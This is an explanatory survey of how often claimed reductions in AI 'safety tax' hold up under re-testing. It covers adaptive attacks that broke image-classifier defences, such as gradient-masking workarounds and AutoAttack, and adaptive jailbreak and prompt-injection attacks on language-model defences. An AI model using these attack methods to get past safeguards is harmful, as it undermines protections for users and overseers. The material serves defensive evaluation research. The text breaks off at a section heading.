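# How Often Claimed Reductions in the Safety Tax Survive Independent Replication and Stronger Attacks

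## What a safety tax is and how a claim to reduce it can fail

The safety tax is the loss of usefulness, accuracy, quality or speed that comes with making an AI model safer. A chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse harmless ones (over-refusal). An image classifier that resists tampering with its input often makes more mistakes on ordinary photographs. Similar losses can arise when a developer marks a model's text so that others can recognise it as machine-made (watermarking), or tries to remove the influence of certain training data (unlearning).

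The size of the tax affects whether anyone adopts the safer model. The essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* points out that customers who care about an ability that safety training has damaged can move to a competitor whose model still has it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to lower the tax, and many papers claim to have found one. Other researchers have retested some of these methods and have not always found the claimed reduction.

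### Definition and origin of the term

The tax is a subtraction:

safety tax = utility before the safety step − utility after it

Utility here means whatever researchers measure as the useful side of the trade-off, such as the share of benchmark questions a model answers correctly. If that share is 70% before safety training and 66% after it, the tax is 4 percentage points. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax this way, using the same set of general tests before and after. The tax is negative if the safety step improved the model. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same subtraction but sets every negative result to zero. If one model loses two points and another gains two, the average tax is zero by the first formula and one point by the second, so random error alone can produce a small tax under the second.

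"Alignment tax" is the older name for the safety tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano meant what is given up by insisting on a system that tries to do what its user wants. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, which gives "safety tax" as a synonym, says the term can cover developer time and extra computing as well as lost performance. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates lost performance from development cost and from delay before release, and suggests measuring lost performance by the extra computing needed to recover it. If a safer model must always produce two answers and keep the better one to match the original, it uses twice the computing, so its tax is 100%.

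*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, measured the tax directly. It compared language models' test scores with and without a long prompt containing fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two sets of programming problems, smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, a language test, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size. Formatting details changed the Lambada scores much more than the prompt did, so a tax of a point or two may reflect the test as much as the model.

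The name "safety tax" spread with work on large reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained one such model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions with safe replies. The paper measured the model's average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests, and the share of harmful questions it answered harmfully. Training on short, fixed refusals cut the harmful share from 60.4% to 0.8%, but it also cut average accuracy from 63.4% to 32.5%, a tax of about 31 percentage points. With longer, reasoned replies from the SafeChain dataset, the tax was only about 7 points.

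### The three numbers behind a claim

After training on SafeChain, the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the harmful questions, so the smaller tax came with much less safety. Those results don't establish that SafeChain cuts the tax from 31 points to 7, because they don't show what its tax would be at a harmful share of 0.8%. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) addresses this problem by fixing the safety target first and then measuring how much capability a model loses in reaching it.

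A tax-reduction claim is thus a comparison. It states that a method gives the same safety at a lower cost than an earlier method, or more safety at the same cost. It rests on a safety score, a utility score and a baseline, which is the simpler or undefended model that serves as the point of comparison. The safety score is often an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack gets what it seeks. If the new method and the baseline method start from the same model, its original utility drops out of the sum:

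reduction = (original utility − baseline utility) − (original utility − new utility) = new utility − baseline utility

So a badly run baseline raises the claimed reduction by exactly as much as a real improvement in the new method would.

Each of the three numbers can mislead in a different way. The safety score comes out too high when the attack is weak. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a standard definition of robustness for image classifiers, which is the classifier's average error when every test image has been given the permitted alteration that does the most damage. Researchers usually can't check every permitted alteration, so they run an attack that searches for damaging ones and record the worst it finds. The true worst case is at least as bad, so a poor search can only make the model look safer than it is. Some defences make the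 search fail without removing the harmful inputs. In gradient masking, for example, the model's gradients point the search the wrong way.

With language models, scoring each attempt adds a further error, which can make a defence look better or worse than it is. Researchers commonly use a second model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that many such judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless, which makes the defence look worse. Conversely, a defence with an output filter similar to the judge can score almost perfectly and still let through harmful answers that both miss.

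Utility is also hard to measure, because no test covers everything people do with a model. Accuracy on unaltered images is a reasonable summary for a classifier with one job, but people use language models for many different tasks. Rando and colleagues observe that a model that refuses every request is both safe and useless. A team that tests only with multiple-choice questions will miss over-refusal, poorer long answers and slower replies.

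A comparison can mislead when researchers tune the baseline less carefully than the new method. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) documents a large case in adversarial training, the standard defence for image classifiers, which trains them on images that an attack has altered. Several newer algorithms had reported better robustness than plain adversarial training. But the plain version gets worse if training goes on too long, and keeping an earlier copy of the model matched almost all of the newer algorithms' gains. In one setting, this cut the error rate on attacked images from 31.1% to 28.4%. Canale lists similar blind spots in measurements of alignment cost: the strength of the red-teaming (a deliberate search for failures), the choice of capability tests and the training recipe.

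### One claim undone in three ways

The figures in this example are invented. A team compares its new method for training a chatbot with standard safety training. Both methods bring the attack success rate down to 10%. Standard training lowers utility by 8 points and the new method lowers it by 1, so the team claims to have reduced the safety tax by 7 points.

| Invented figures | No safety training | Standard training | New method |
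|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, original attack | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Utility, original benchmark | 70 | 62 | 69 |
| Attack success, attacks tuned to each method | 85% | 25% | 80% |
| Utility, wider set of tasks | 66 | 58 | 58 |
| Utility, original benchmark, standard training better tuned (attack success still 10%) | 70 | 69 | 69 |

Suppose first that another team designs an attack for each method. Attacks on the new method now succeed 80% of the time, compared with 85% with no safety training. Standard training still holds the rate to 25%. The new method's tax of 1 point was measured correctly, but the method added hardly any safety.

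Or suppose the original attack was strong enough, and the second team widens the utility test instead, adding long programming tasks and harmless questions that sound dangerous. On this test, both methods lower the model's score by 8 points. The new method had avoided losses only on the kind of question in the first benchmark.

In the last variant, every figure published for the new method is correct, but the first team ran standard training for too long. When the second team stops it earlier, standard training reaches the same safety with a utility of 69, so the new method no longer saves 7 points.

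### What the attacker knows and may do

Whether an attack counts against a claim depends on the threat model, which is the stated set of assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge and resources, and about what the attacker may change. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence, because without it no experiment could fairly contradict the claim. A typical threat model for images lets the attacker change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255 and counts any wrong label as a success. An attack that makes larger changes may reveal a real weakness, but it does not contradict a claim that covers only changes of up to 8 steps.

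An attacker with white-box access knows the whole model, including its parameters. Black-box access means working from outside, for example by sending inputs and looking at the outputs. In either case, keeping the defence's design secret does not count as protection. Carlini and colleagues take this rule from cryptography, where it is called Kerckhoffs' principle. A defender may still keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and hard to extract.

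The limits on attackers are much looser for language models. According to Rando and colleagues, researchers almost always let the attacker write any input. Some threat models also let the attacker retrain the model. Because there is no agreed bound comparable to the pixel limit, two defences with the same attack success rate may have faced very different attackers.

The difference between static and adaptive attacks explains most revised safety scores. Static attacks are a fixed set made without regard to the defence under test, while adaptive attacks are designed or tuned for that defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) ran adaptive attacks on 12 defences for language models. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

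The gap is sometimes narrower. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares static and adaptive attacks on defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads during a task. The comparison uses the success rate of the most successful attack of each kind against each defence. Averaged over the defences, this rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive attacks on the model Qwen3-4B, and the gap on a Llama model was 11.5 points. The adaptive attacks ran on only 40 cases per model, chosen from those where the model was vulnerable, because running them on every case would have cost too much. That choice may partly explain the size of the gap.

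Static tests can also rank defences wrongly, and the ranking matters more to a tax-reduction claim than the absolute scores do. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes two defences that performed similarly under static attacks but had attack success rates of 16.3% and 31.3% under an adaptive one. If one had been the new method and the other its baseline, re-testing only the new method would not have settled how they compared.

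### Why a refutation is easier than a proof

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", meaning that a defence is robust only if no attack within the threat model works. A single successful attack therefore refutes the claim. However many attacks fail, a better one may still exist. Random testing is especially weak evidence. If a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly.

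If a paper reports an attack success rate of 10%, a method of attack that succeeds much more often under the same threat model refutes the claim. One more harmful answer is not enough, because the reported rate already allows for some.

No later attack can overturn a correct mathematical proof, and for some classifiers researchers can prove that no alteration below a given size changes the answer. But the proofs usually cover only a specific set of test images, and in 2019 Carlini and colleagues found that they guaranteed far less robustness than the best unproven defences appeared to have.

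Likewise, a claim of "no loss of utility" covers every task, so one well-measured loss on a task that users care about is enough to refute it.

### Replication and re-test

A replication reruns the original method and test to check the published numbers. A re-test measures the published method with a stronger attack, a wider utility test or a better baseline. The invented chatbot method would pass a replication in all three variants, because its published numbers were correct for the tests that produced them, so only a re-test would expose the problem. A successful replication therefore rules out mistakes and lucky runs but is no evidence that the attack was strong enough.

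Both kinds of check need access to the method, and rebuilding one from its description is slow. Carlini and colleagues mention a study of defences from a 2018 conference in which re-implementing the defences took five times as long as attacking them, and they ask developers to release both code and trained models. Some models are available only as an online service. Rando and colleagues point out that companies update these models without notice, so if a result can't be reproduced, the original may have been wrong or the model may have changed.

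Some checks fall between the two kinds. According to Huang and colleagues, SafeChain reported that training on its dataset could improve reasoning on some benchmarks, but their own tests found a loss. They used a subset of 1,000 SafeChain examples, and the loss on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, was about 7 points for s1.1-32B and 1 point for a DeepSeek model. This is good evidence that the benefit is not general, but it does not show that the original measurements were wrong.

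### Four outcomes

A claim's outcome depends on how much of its published advantage over the baseline remains in a re-test. The claim held if the advantage is about the same size, shrank if it is smaller, and collapsed if none remains. It is untested if nobody outside the original team has checked the advantage. "Held" is always provisional, because a better attack may still reduce or eliminate the advantage.

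Small differences are hard to distinguish from chance. In the comparison of layered defences, the layered method had an attack success rate 4.7 points lower than a simple reminder to the model to behave safely, but with 300 test prompts the difference was not statistically significant. Few papers check whether their differences could be due to chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If a paper reports a two-point reduction in the safety tax without a margin of error, the reduction may not be real, and a re-test that finds a one-point reduction does not clearly show that it shrank.

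The most common case that is hard to classify is a re-test in which the new method's safety score fell and nobody re-tested the baseline. The baseline's score might have fallen just as far, leaving the advantage intact, so classing every such case as "shrank" would assume that the baseline's score did not change. The classification depends on how much protection the method still gives. If the method is now about as easy to attack as the undefended model, the claim has collapsed regardless of the baseline, because the undefended model is about as safe and has no safety tax. An attack success rate above 90% also counts as a collapse, even without a figure for the undefended model, because the method can then be adding very little protection. If substantial protection remains, the advantage is classed as "untested" and the fall in the safety score is recorded with that label.

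An outcome is also specific to the model and test that produced it. When the attacks became adaptive, the layered defence lost 7.7 points on a Llama model and 35.3 points on a Qwen model. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore record each attack result with its target model, judge, attacker access and number of attempts, and each defence result with its loss of utility. They avoid comparing numbers across papers whose test conditions differ in ways that matter.

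A new claim counts as untested, however strongly it is worded, until someone other than the developers has tried to break the method, widened the utility tests or tuned the baselines. In November 2026 Sun and colleagues described SAVeR², a training method for reasoning models, as "effectively eliminating the safety tax". They tested models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters and measured over-refusal as well as reasoning, which is broader evidence than many such papers offer. The claim is still untested because all of this evidence comes from the developers.

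## Image-classifier defences and the first adapted attacks, 2014 to 2020

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. According to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), Christian Szegedy and colleagues were the first to fool deep neural networks with changes that people cannot see. In one example, the classifier AlexNet labels an altered image of a dog as an ostrich. An altered image often fools other classifiers too, even ones with a different design and training data.

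Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that classifiers are vulnerable because they behave too much like simple sums. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker shifts every value by a small amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every shift then pushes the total the same way, and the total rises by

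ε × m × n

where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If the attacker moves each one by 8 steps out of 255 (ε ≈ 0.031) and the weights have an invented average size of 0.1, the total rises by about 9.6. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the total by about 0.2. A classifier can therefore withstand random noise and still fail against a deliberate change of the same size.

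Goodfellow and colleagues found that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for a similar trick to work. The loss measures how wrong the model's answer is, and its gradient shows whether raising each pixel's value would increase or decrease the loss. The attacker computes this gradient and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. This single step is called the fast gradient sign method. With ε set to a quarter of the range from black to white, it caused one network to misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits.

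Researchers limit how much an attacker may change an image because a large enough change turns any picture into a different picture. They usually cap the largest change to any pixel, though some cap the number of altered pixels or the overall distance between the two images. Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits match real attackers poorly, but they expect a classifier that fails under them to fail under more realistic conditions too. A limit can also be too loose for a meaningful test. An attacker who may change each pixel by half its range can turn every image into the same grey square, and no classifier can do better than guessing on those.

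### Adversarial training and its cost

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the basic attack in this field, repeats the gradient step many times. It usually starts from a random point within the limit and then applies the rule

next image = clip(current image + α × sign of the loss gradient)

where α is the step size. Clipping moves any pixel that has gone past the limit back to it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and reached similar losses every time. They took this as evidence that no other attack based on gradients would do much better.

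They then used PGD to produce the altered images for adversarial training, and wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the network's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the attacker's change and L for the loss. The attack looks for the δ that raises the loss most, and training adjusts θ to reduce that worst-case loss. If the worst loss within the limit is small for an image, no permitted attack on that image can succeed. PGD only estimates the worst loss, so a small loss under PGD does not prove that every permitted attack will fail.

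In an earlier form of adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues trained on images from the fast gradient sign method. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and errors on ordinary digits also fell slightly, so the safety tax was negative. Mądry and colleagues later found that, at larger perturbation limits, networks trained on this single-step attack had no robustness against PGD.

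Training against PGD protected classifiers from attack but lowered their clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the same network design reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training, a tax of 7.9 percentage points. When attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 levels, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 56.1% against the single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

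Mądry and colleagues attributed the loss of accuracy to the shape of the boundary between classes. A robust classifier has to put each training image and every permitted alteration of it on the correct side, which takes a more complicated boundary and a larger network than ordinary classification does. Small networks could gain robustness only by losing accuracy on ordinary images, and some ended up predicting the same class for every image.

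Adversarial training is also slow. Mądry and colleagues ran seven attack steps on each batch of CIFAR-10 images before updating the network, so each update took about eight gradient computations instead of the one needed in ordinary training. Other researchers hoped to avoid these drawbacks by adding a filter, a detector or a source of randomness to an ordinary classifier, or by changing its training in a way that needed less computation.

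### Defensive distillation, 2016

Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities that a first network assigns to each label. During training, both networks divide their raw scores by a constant, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) rebuilt the defence for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found that its clean accuracy was only slightly lower than an ordinary network's, at 99.1% compared with 99.4%. With a temperature of 100, the defence had reportedly cut the success rate of an existing attack to 0.45%.

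The attack failed because the temperature inflated the network's scores. A network whose scores are divided by 100 during training learns to produce scores about 100 times larger, and it keeps producing them when the division stops. The existing attack chose pixels by their effect on these raw scores, so it gave a change from −100 to −90, which hardly affects the final probabilities, the same importance as a change from 10 to 0, which can reverse the answer. This flaw mattered little on an ordinary network, but the larger scores made it worse.

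Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by 100 again, measured each pixel's effect on the final probabilities and made a small change to the selection rule. The attack then succeeded on 96.4% of images, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. On a network without the defence, it succeeded on 86%. They admit that this comparison slightly favours the undefended network, because they had tuned the attack for distillation. Even so, the defence had added no visible protection, so the claim that it protected the network at a low tax did not hold.

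### Ten detectors, 2017

A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and rejects images that look tampered with. Its safety tax is mainly the ordinary images it rejects by mistake. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers who did not know a detector existed, attackers who knew how the defender had trained it, and attackers who knew all its parameters.

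Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their developers believed, even when the attacker was unaware of them. One, which read the internal layers of the network, caught 99% of the images from two simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also rejected 28% of ordinary images. They had to build this detector themselves and found it very sensitive to training choices, so flaws in their copy may explain part of the shortfall. They also had to build many of the others, since seven of the ten had no public code.

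Another detector looked for unusual patterns in parts of the image that vary little. It worked on MNIST because the digits sit in the middle of a frame whose outer pixels are almost always black, and standard attacks had put faint marks there. An attacker who leaves the border alone escapes detection. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between altered and ordinary images.

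All ten detectors failed when the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier and the detector. Carlini and Wagner added the detector's score to the attack's loss to find images that fooled both. Five of the detectors added no robustness against these attacks.

The best of the ten detectors switched off parts of the network at random and rejected images on which the answers varied. It still caught 60% of the altered images in Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They then searched for images that fooled many random versions of the network at once, and 98% of attempts succeeded. On CIFAR-10 this took changes about five times as large as before, but they were still invisible. The second attack reduced the detector's advantage without eliminating it. An evaluation that stopped after the first attack could easily have reported that the defence was robust.

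### Nine defences from one conference, 2018

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They included all nine accepted papers that argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, and excluded two papers with proofs and one that covered only black-box attacks. Because they did not pick the weakest-looking papers, their results are better evidence about the field than a list of broken defences would be. They used each paper's own threat model and data.

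Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking in which the defence's design makes the gradient missing, random or useless. New attacks circumvented six of the seven completely and the other partly.

| Defence | Main idea | Gradient problem | Data | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
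| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects altered images by their distance from neighbouring ones | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off units of the network at random | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
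| PixelDefend | Redraws the image with a generative model | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Redraws the image with another type of generative model | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on images altered by PGD | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains partly on images altered to fool an earlier network | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

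Adversarial training kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, close to the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported, so their result held up. Defense-GAN kept 55% on MNIST, a much easier dataset, so the higher figure does not make it the better defence. Its protection was substantial, but its advantage over rival methods counts as untested because nobody attacked one under the same perturbation limit. The modest 16% reported for cascade adversarial training also held up, though plain adversarial training keeps over 70% under the same limit.

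Thermometer encoding offers the most direct test of a tax-reduction claim because its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported a large gain, to 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues replicated the 80% with the developers' own attack, but cut it to 30% with a new attack, well below the accuracy of adversarial training alone. The developers had trained the network against an attack that could not find the worst images, so it never learned to resist them.

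### How the new attacks recovered the gradient

Shattered gradients come from a step that has no usable derivative, such as rounding. Attackers can run the defence unchanged to compute the model's answer, then replace that step with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues named this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation.

In the simplest case, a filter g cleans the image before it reaches the classifier f. A good filter changes an ordinary image very little, so g(x) is close to x. The attacker can therefore treat the filter as the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1. This gives

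gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at the filtered image g(x)

Suppose a filter g rounds each pixel to the nearest ten, and a toy classifier with one pixel x computes the score 3 × g(x) and answers "dog" if the score is above 130. The pixel starts at 48, which the filter rounds to 50, so the score is 150. Slightly higher or lower values also round to 50, so the true gradient is zero and an ordinary attack can't use it to choose a direction. If the attacker replaces the filter with the identity function when computing the gradient, the gradient is 3, so the attacker lowers the pixel. A step of 2 brings it to 46, which still rounds to 50 and leaves the score unchanged. A second step brings it to 44, which rounds to 40. The score drops to 120 and the answer is no longer "dog", after a total change of 4, well within a limit of 8.

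The attacker has to keep the real filter when computing the classifier's output. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute there as well made the attack far weaker or useless. Because the substitute gradient is slightly wrong at each step, the attack often needs more steps.

Stochastic gradients arise when a defence makes random choices. A gradient computed for one random choice may be wrong for the next, so the attacker averages gradients over many choices at every step. This technique, Expectation over Transformation, defeated a defence that randomly resized and padded images. The defence's developers had dismissed an attack on the full range of random choices as computationally impossible and reported 32.8% accuracy against their own strongest attack. Averaging reduced accuracy to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten of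 ten trials.

Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence processes the image through a long chain of computations. The gradient is a product of many factors, one for each stage, so it can shrink almost to nothing or grow out of control. The attacker can avoid computing this gradient by describing the image with different variables, chosen so that the defence would leave every candidate image unchanged, and searching over those variables instead. This would defeat a perfect version of Defense-GAN, but the real version altered even those images, so the attack failed. The substitute-gradient method succeeded against it only 45% of the time.

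### Warning signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a reader suspect that an attack has failed for the wrong reason:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps, although the longer search should do at least as well.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
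- An attack with no limit on the size of the change succeeds less than 100% of the time.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack finds none.
- A looser limit does not raise the success rate.

The thermometer developers' own results contained one of these signs. Images they made to fool a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack left it at 80%. A reader could have spotted the problem without running any code. But Carlini and colleagues, who turned these checks and many others into a list for researchers, warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass them all.

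### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests, 2020

The lesson was to test each defence with an adaptive attack, and researchers quickly began doing so. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and then to nearly all. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them using only well-known techniques.

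Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how many defences fail, but they did report every defence they had selected. Carlini is an author of every re-test described here, and Mądry, whose training method served as a standard of comparison, was a co-author of this one. The conclusions do not depend on their word alone, because Tramèr and colleagues published their attacks and contacted the developers of all thirteen defences. Twelve of the development teams replied and confirmed the results.

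For three of the defences, the study allows a comparison with a robust classifier that lacks the new component:

| Defence, on CIFAR-10 | Reported robust accuracy | Robust accuracy in the re-test | Robust classifier without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | over 40% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | over 40% |
| Mixup Inference | about 57% | 43.9% | 42.5% |

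The first two defences made adversarial training worse, for the same reason thermometer encoding did. Mixup Inference, which blends each image with others before classifying it, kept 1.4 points of its lead of about 14.5. Tramèr and colleagues thought a longer attack would probably reduce its accuracy further, but they did not run one because the defence made each attempt so slow.

Several of these methods slowed classification, which was part of their safety tax. One detector classified each image thousands of times with different random noise. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks, but the re-test reduced this to zero. A version of ME-Net needed about a second of processing per image, and its accuracy fell to 13%.

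### Why the authors' own adaptive attacks missed the flaw

Some teams tested their defence with an adaptive attack that had broken an older one, but did not work out how the attack needed to change. ME-Net, for example, deletes pixels at random and then reconstructs the image. Its developers correctly replaced the reconstruction step with the identity function when computing gradients, but they did not average the gradients over the random deletions. Adding this averaging was enough to reduce the adversarially trained version's accuracy under attack from 50% to 32%.

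Other attacks stopped too soon. One defence combined several deliberately different networks. Its original evaluation used many attacks, but several were nearly identical and ran for only ten steps. It found 48.4% accuracy when each pixel could change by up to about 2.5 brightness levels. Tripling the size of each attack step reduced accuracy to 26%. Accuracy then fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three attempts per image. Repeating a different type of attack a few times reduced it to zero.

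A subtler error is choosing the wrong loss. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected one defence, which paired a classifier with a separate detector for each class, to survive. To get a wrong answer accepted, an attacker needs to fool only the detector for the class the classifier chooses. The developers' attack raised the highest score among all the wrong classes' detectors, so it could use up its permitted changes on a detector that played no part in the decision. Targeting one wrong class at a time cut accuracy from 30% to 11%, with the detectors set to reject 5% of ordinary images. Running the original attack for longer might not have helped, because a higher loss did not always bring it closer to success.

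Complicated defences also led their developers to build complicated attacks to test them. One team combined four goals in a single loss, without adjustable weights to balance most of them, and its version of PGD left out the step that keeps only the sign of the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues used a much simpler attack on the same defence. They made an image that the network confidently misclassified, then blended it with the original until the mixture passed both of the defence's checks. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero, with none of the attack images detected.

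Developers sometimes misread signs that something was wrong. One team reported nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could move every pixel by half its range, enough to turn any image grey. They cited the graph of these results as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell as the limit grew. Accuracy was so high because a series of logarithms and exponentials made the gradients numerically unstable. After Tramèr and colleagues removed the unneeded operations and strengthened the attack, accuracy under the usual limit of 8 steps fell from 57% to below 5%.

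Another explanation from Carlini and colleagues is that researchers who have spent months building a defence easily believe it works, and must then try as hard as they can to prove themselves wrong. They welcome a failed attack, so they have less reason to ask why it failed.

The honeypot defence plants a deliberate weakness in a network so that attacks exploit it and leave a recognisable trace. Its developers reported a detection score of at least 0.97 against earlier attacks, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) reduced the score to 0.46 with the same loss formula that the developers had tried without success, and to 0.02 with a refined attack. He could not explain why the developers' attempt had failed. The work took him two and a half hours from first looking at the code. The developers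 then changed the defence, and Carlini did not test the new version.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that researchers must design adaptive attacks by hand for each defence. They argued that, for any fixed attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. AutoAttack, an automated set of standard attacks, had only partly broken two of the defences that their own attacks broke completely.

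## The 2020 re-test of published image models with one standard attack

Designing an attack by hand for each defence is slow, and the results are hard to compare because the attacks differ. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) instead built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune, and ran it on more than 50 image classifiers from 35 papers. They recommended it as a minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

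### Why PGD had overestimated robustness

Most earlier papers had used PGD or a weaker version of it. PGD changes the image by the same amount at every step, and the best amount differs from model to model. On one defence, steps of a tenth of the perturbation limit left accuracy at 17.0%, while steps of twice the limit cut it to 4.4%. On another, the larger steps were less effective, leaving accuracy at 48.8% compared with 44.5%. A team that tries only one step size may pick one that fails on its defence. Running the attack for longer helps little, because the loss soon stops rising.

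Croce and Hein's replacement, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size as it runs. It starts with steps of twice the limit to search widely. It first checks its progress after 22 of 100 steps, then at shorter intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the highest loss so far has stopped rising, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image found.

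The loss was another weakness. PGD usually tries to raise the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. As p approaches 1, the gradient of this loss shrinks towards zero. Suppose a model gives three labels the scores 10, 6 and 2, and the first label is correct. Then p is about 0.98 and the gradient is usable. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes none of the model's answers, but it brings p so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient becomes zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Inflated scores had similarly protected defensive distillation from the attack it was first tested against.

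Croce and Hein therefore designed a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR loss = −(score of the correct label − highest score among the other labels) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Both sets of invented scores give −0.5, and the loss rises above zero once the model answers wrongly. The choice of loss can matter a great deal. For one re-tested model, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy from 81.3% on clean images to only 79.7% with the cross-entropy loss, but to 41.2% with the DLR loss.

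### Why AutoAttack combines four attacks

AutoAttack's first two attacks are runs of Auto-PGD, one with each loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it. It tries random changes and keeps those that bring the model closer to a wrong answer. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly before any change and under all four attacks.

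The combined figure can be lower than the result of any single attack, because different attacks succeed on different images. One model's accuracy was 59.1%, 33.6%, 31.2% and 64.2% against the four attacks separately, but 29.4% against all of them together. Each attack was also much weaker than the best attack on at least one model. The largest gap in remaining accuracy was 89 percentage points for Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and 12 for Auto-PGD with the DLR loss.

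The k-Winners-Take-All defence shows that AutoAttack's mix of attacks helps but can still overstate robustness. FAB fooled the model on no extra images, while Square Attack cut accuracy to 20.4% and the full set of attacks cut it to 18.5%. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack more attempts, accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive attack had broken a version of the same defence almost completely.

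### Results for deterministic and randomised models

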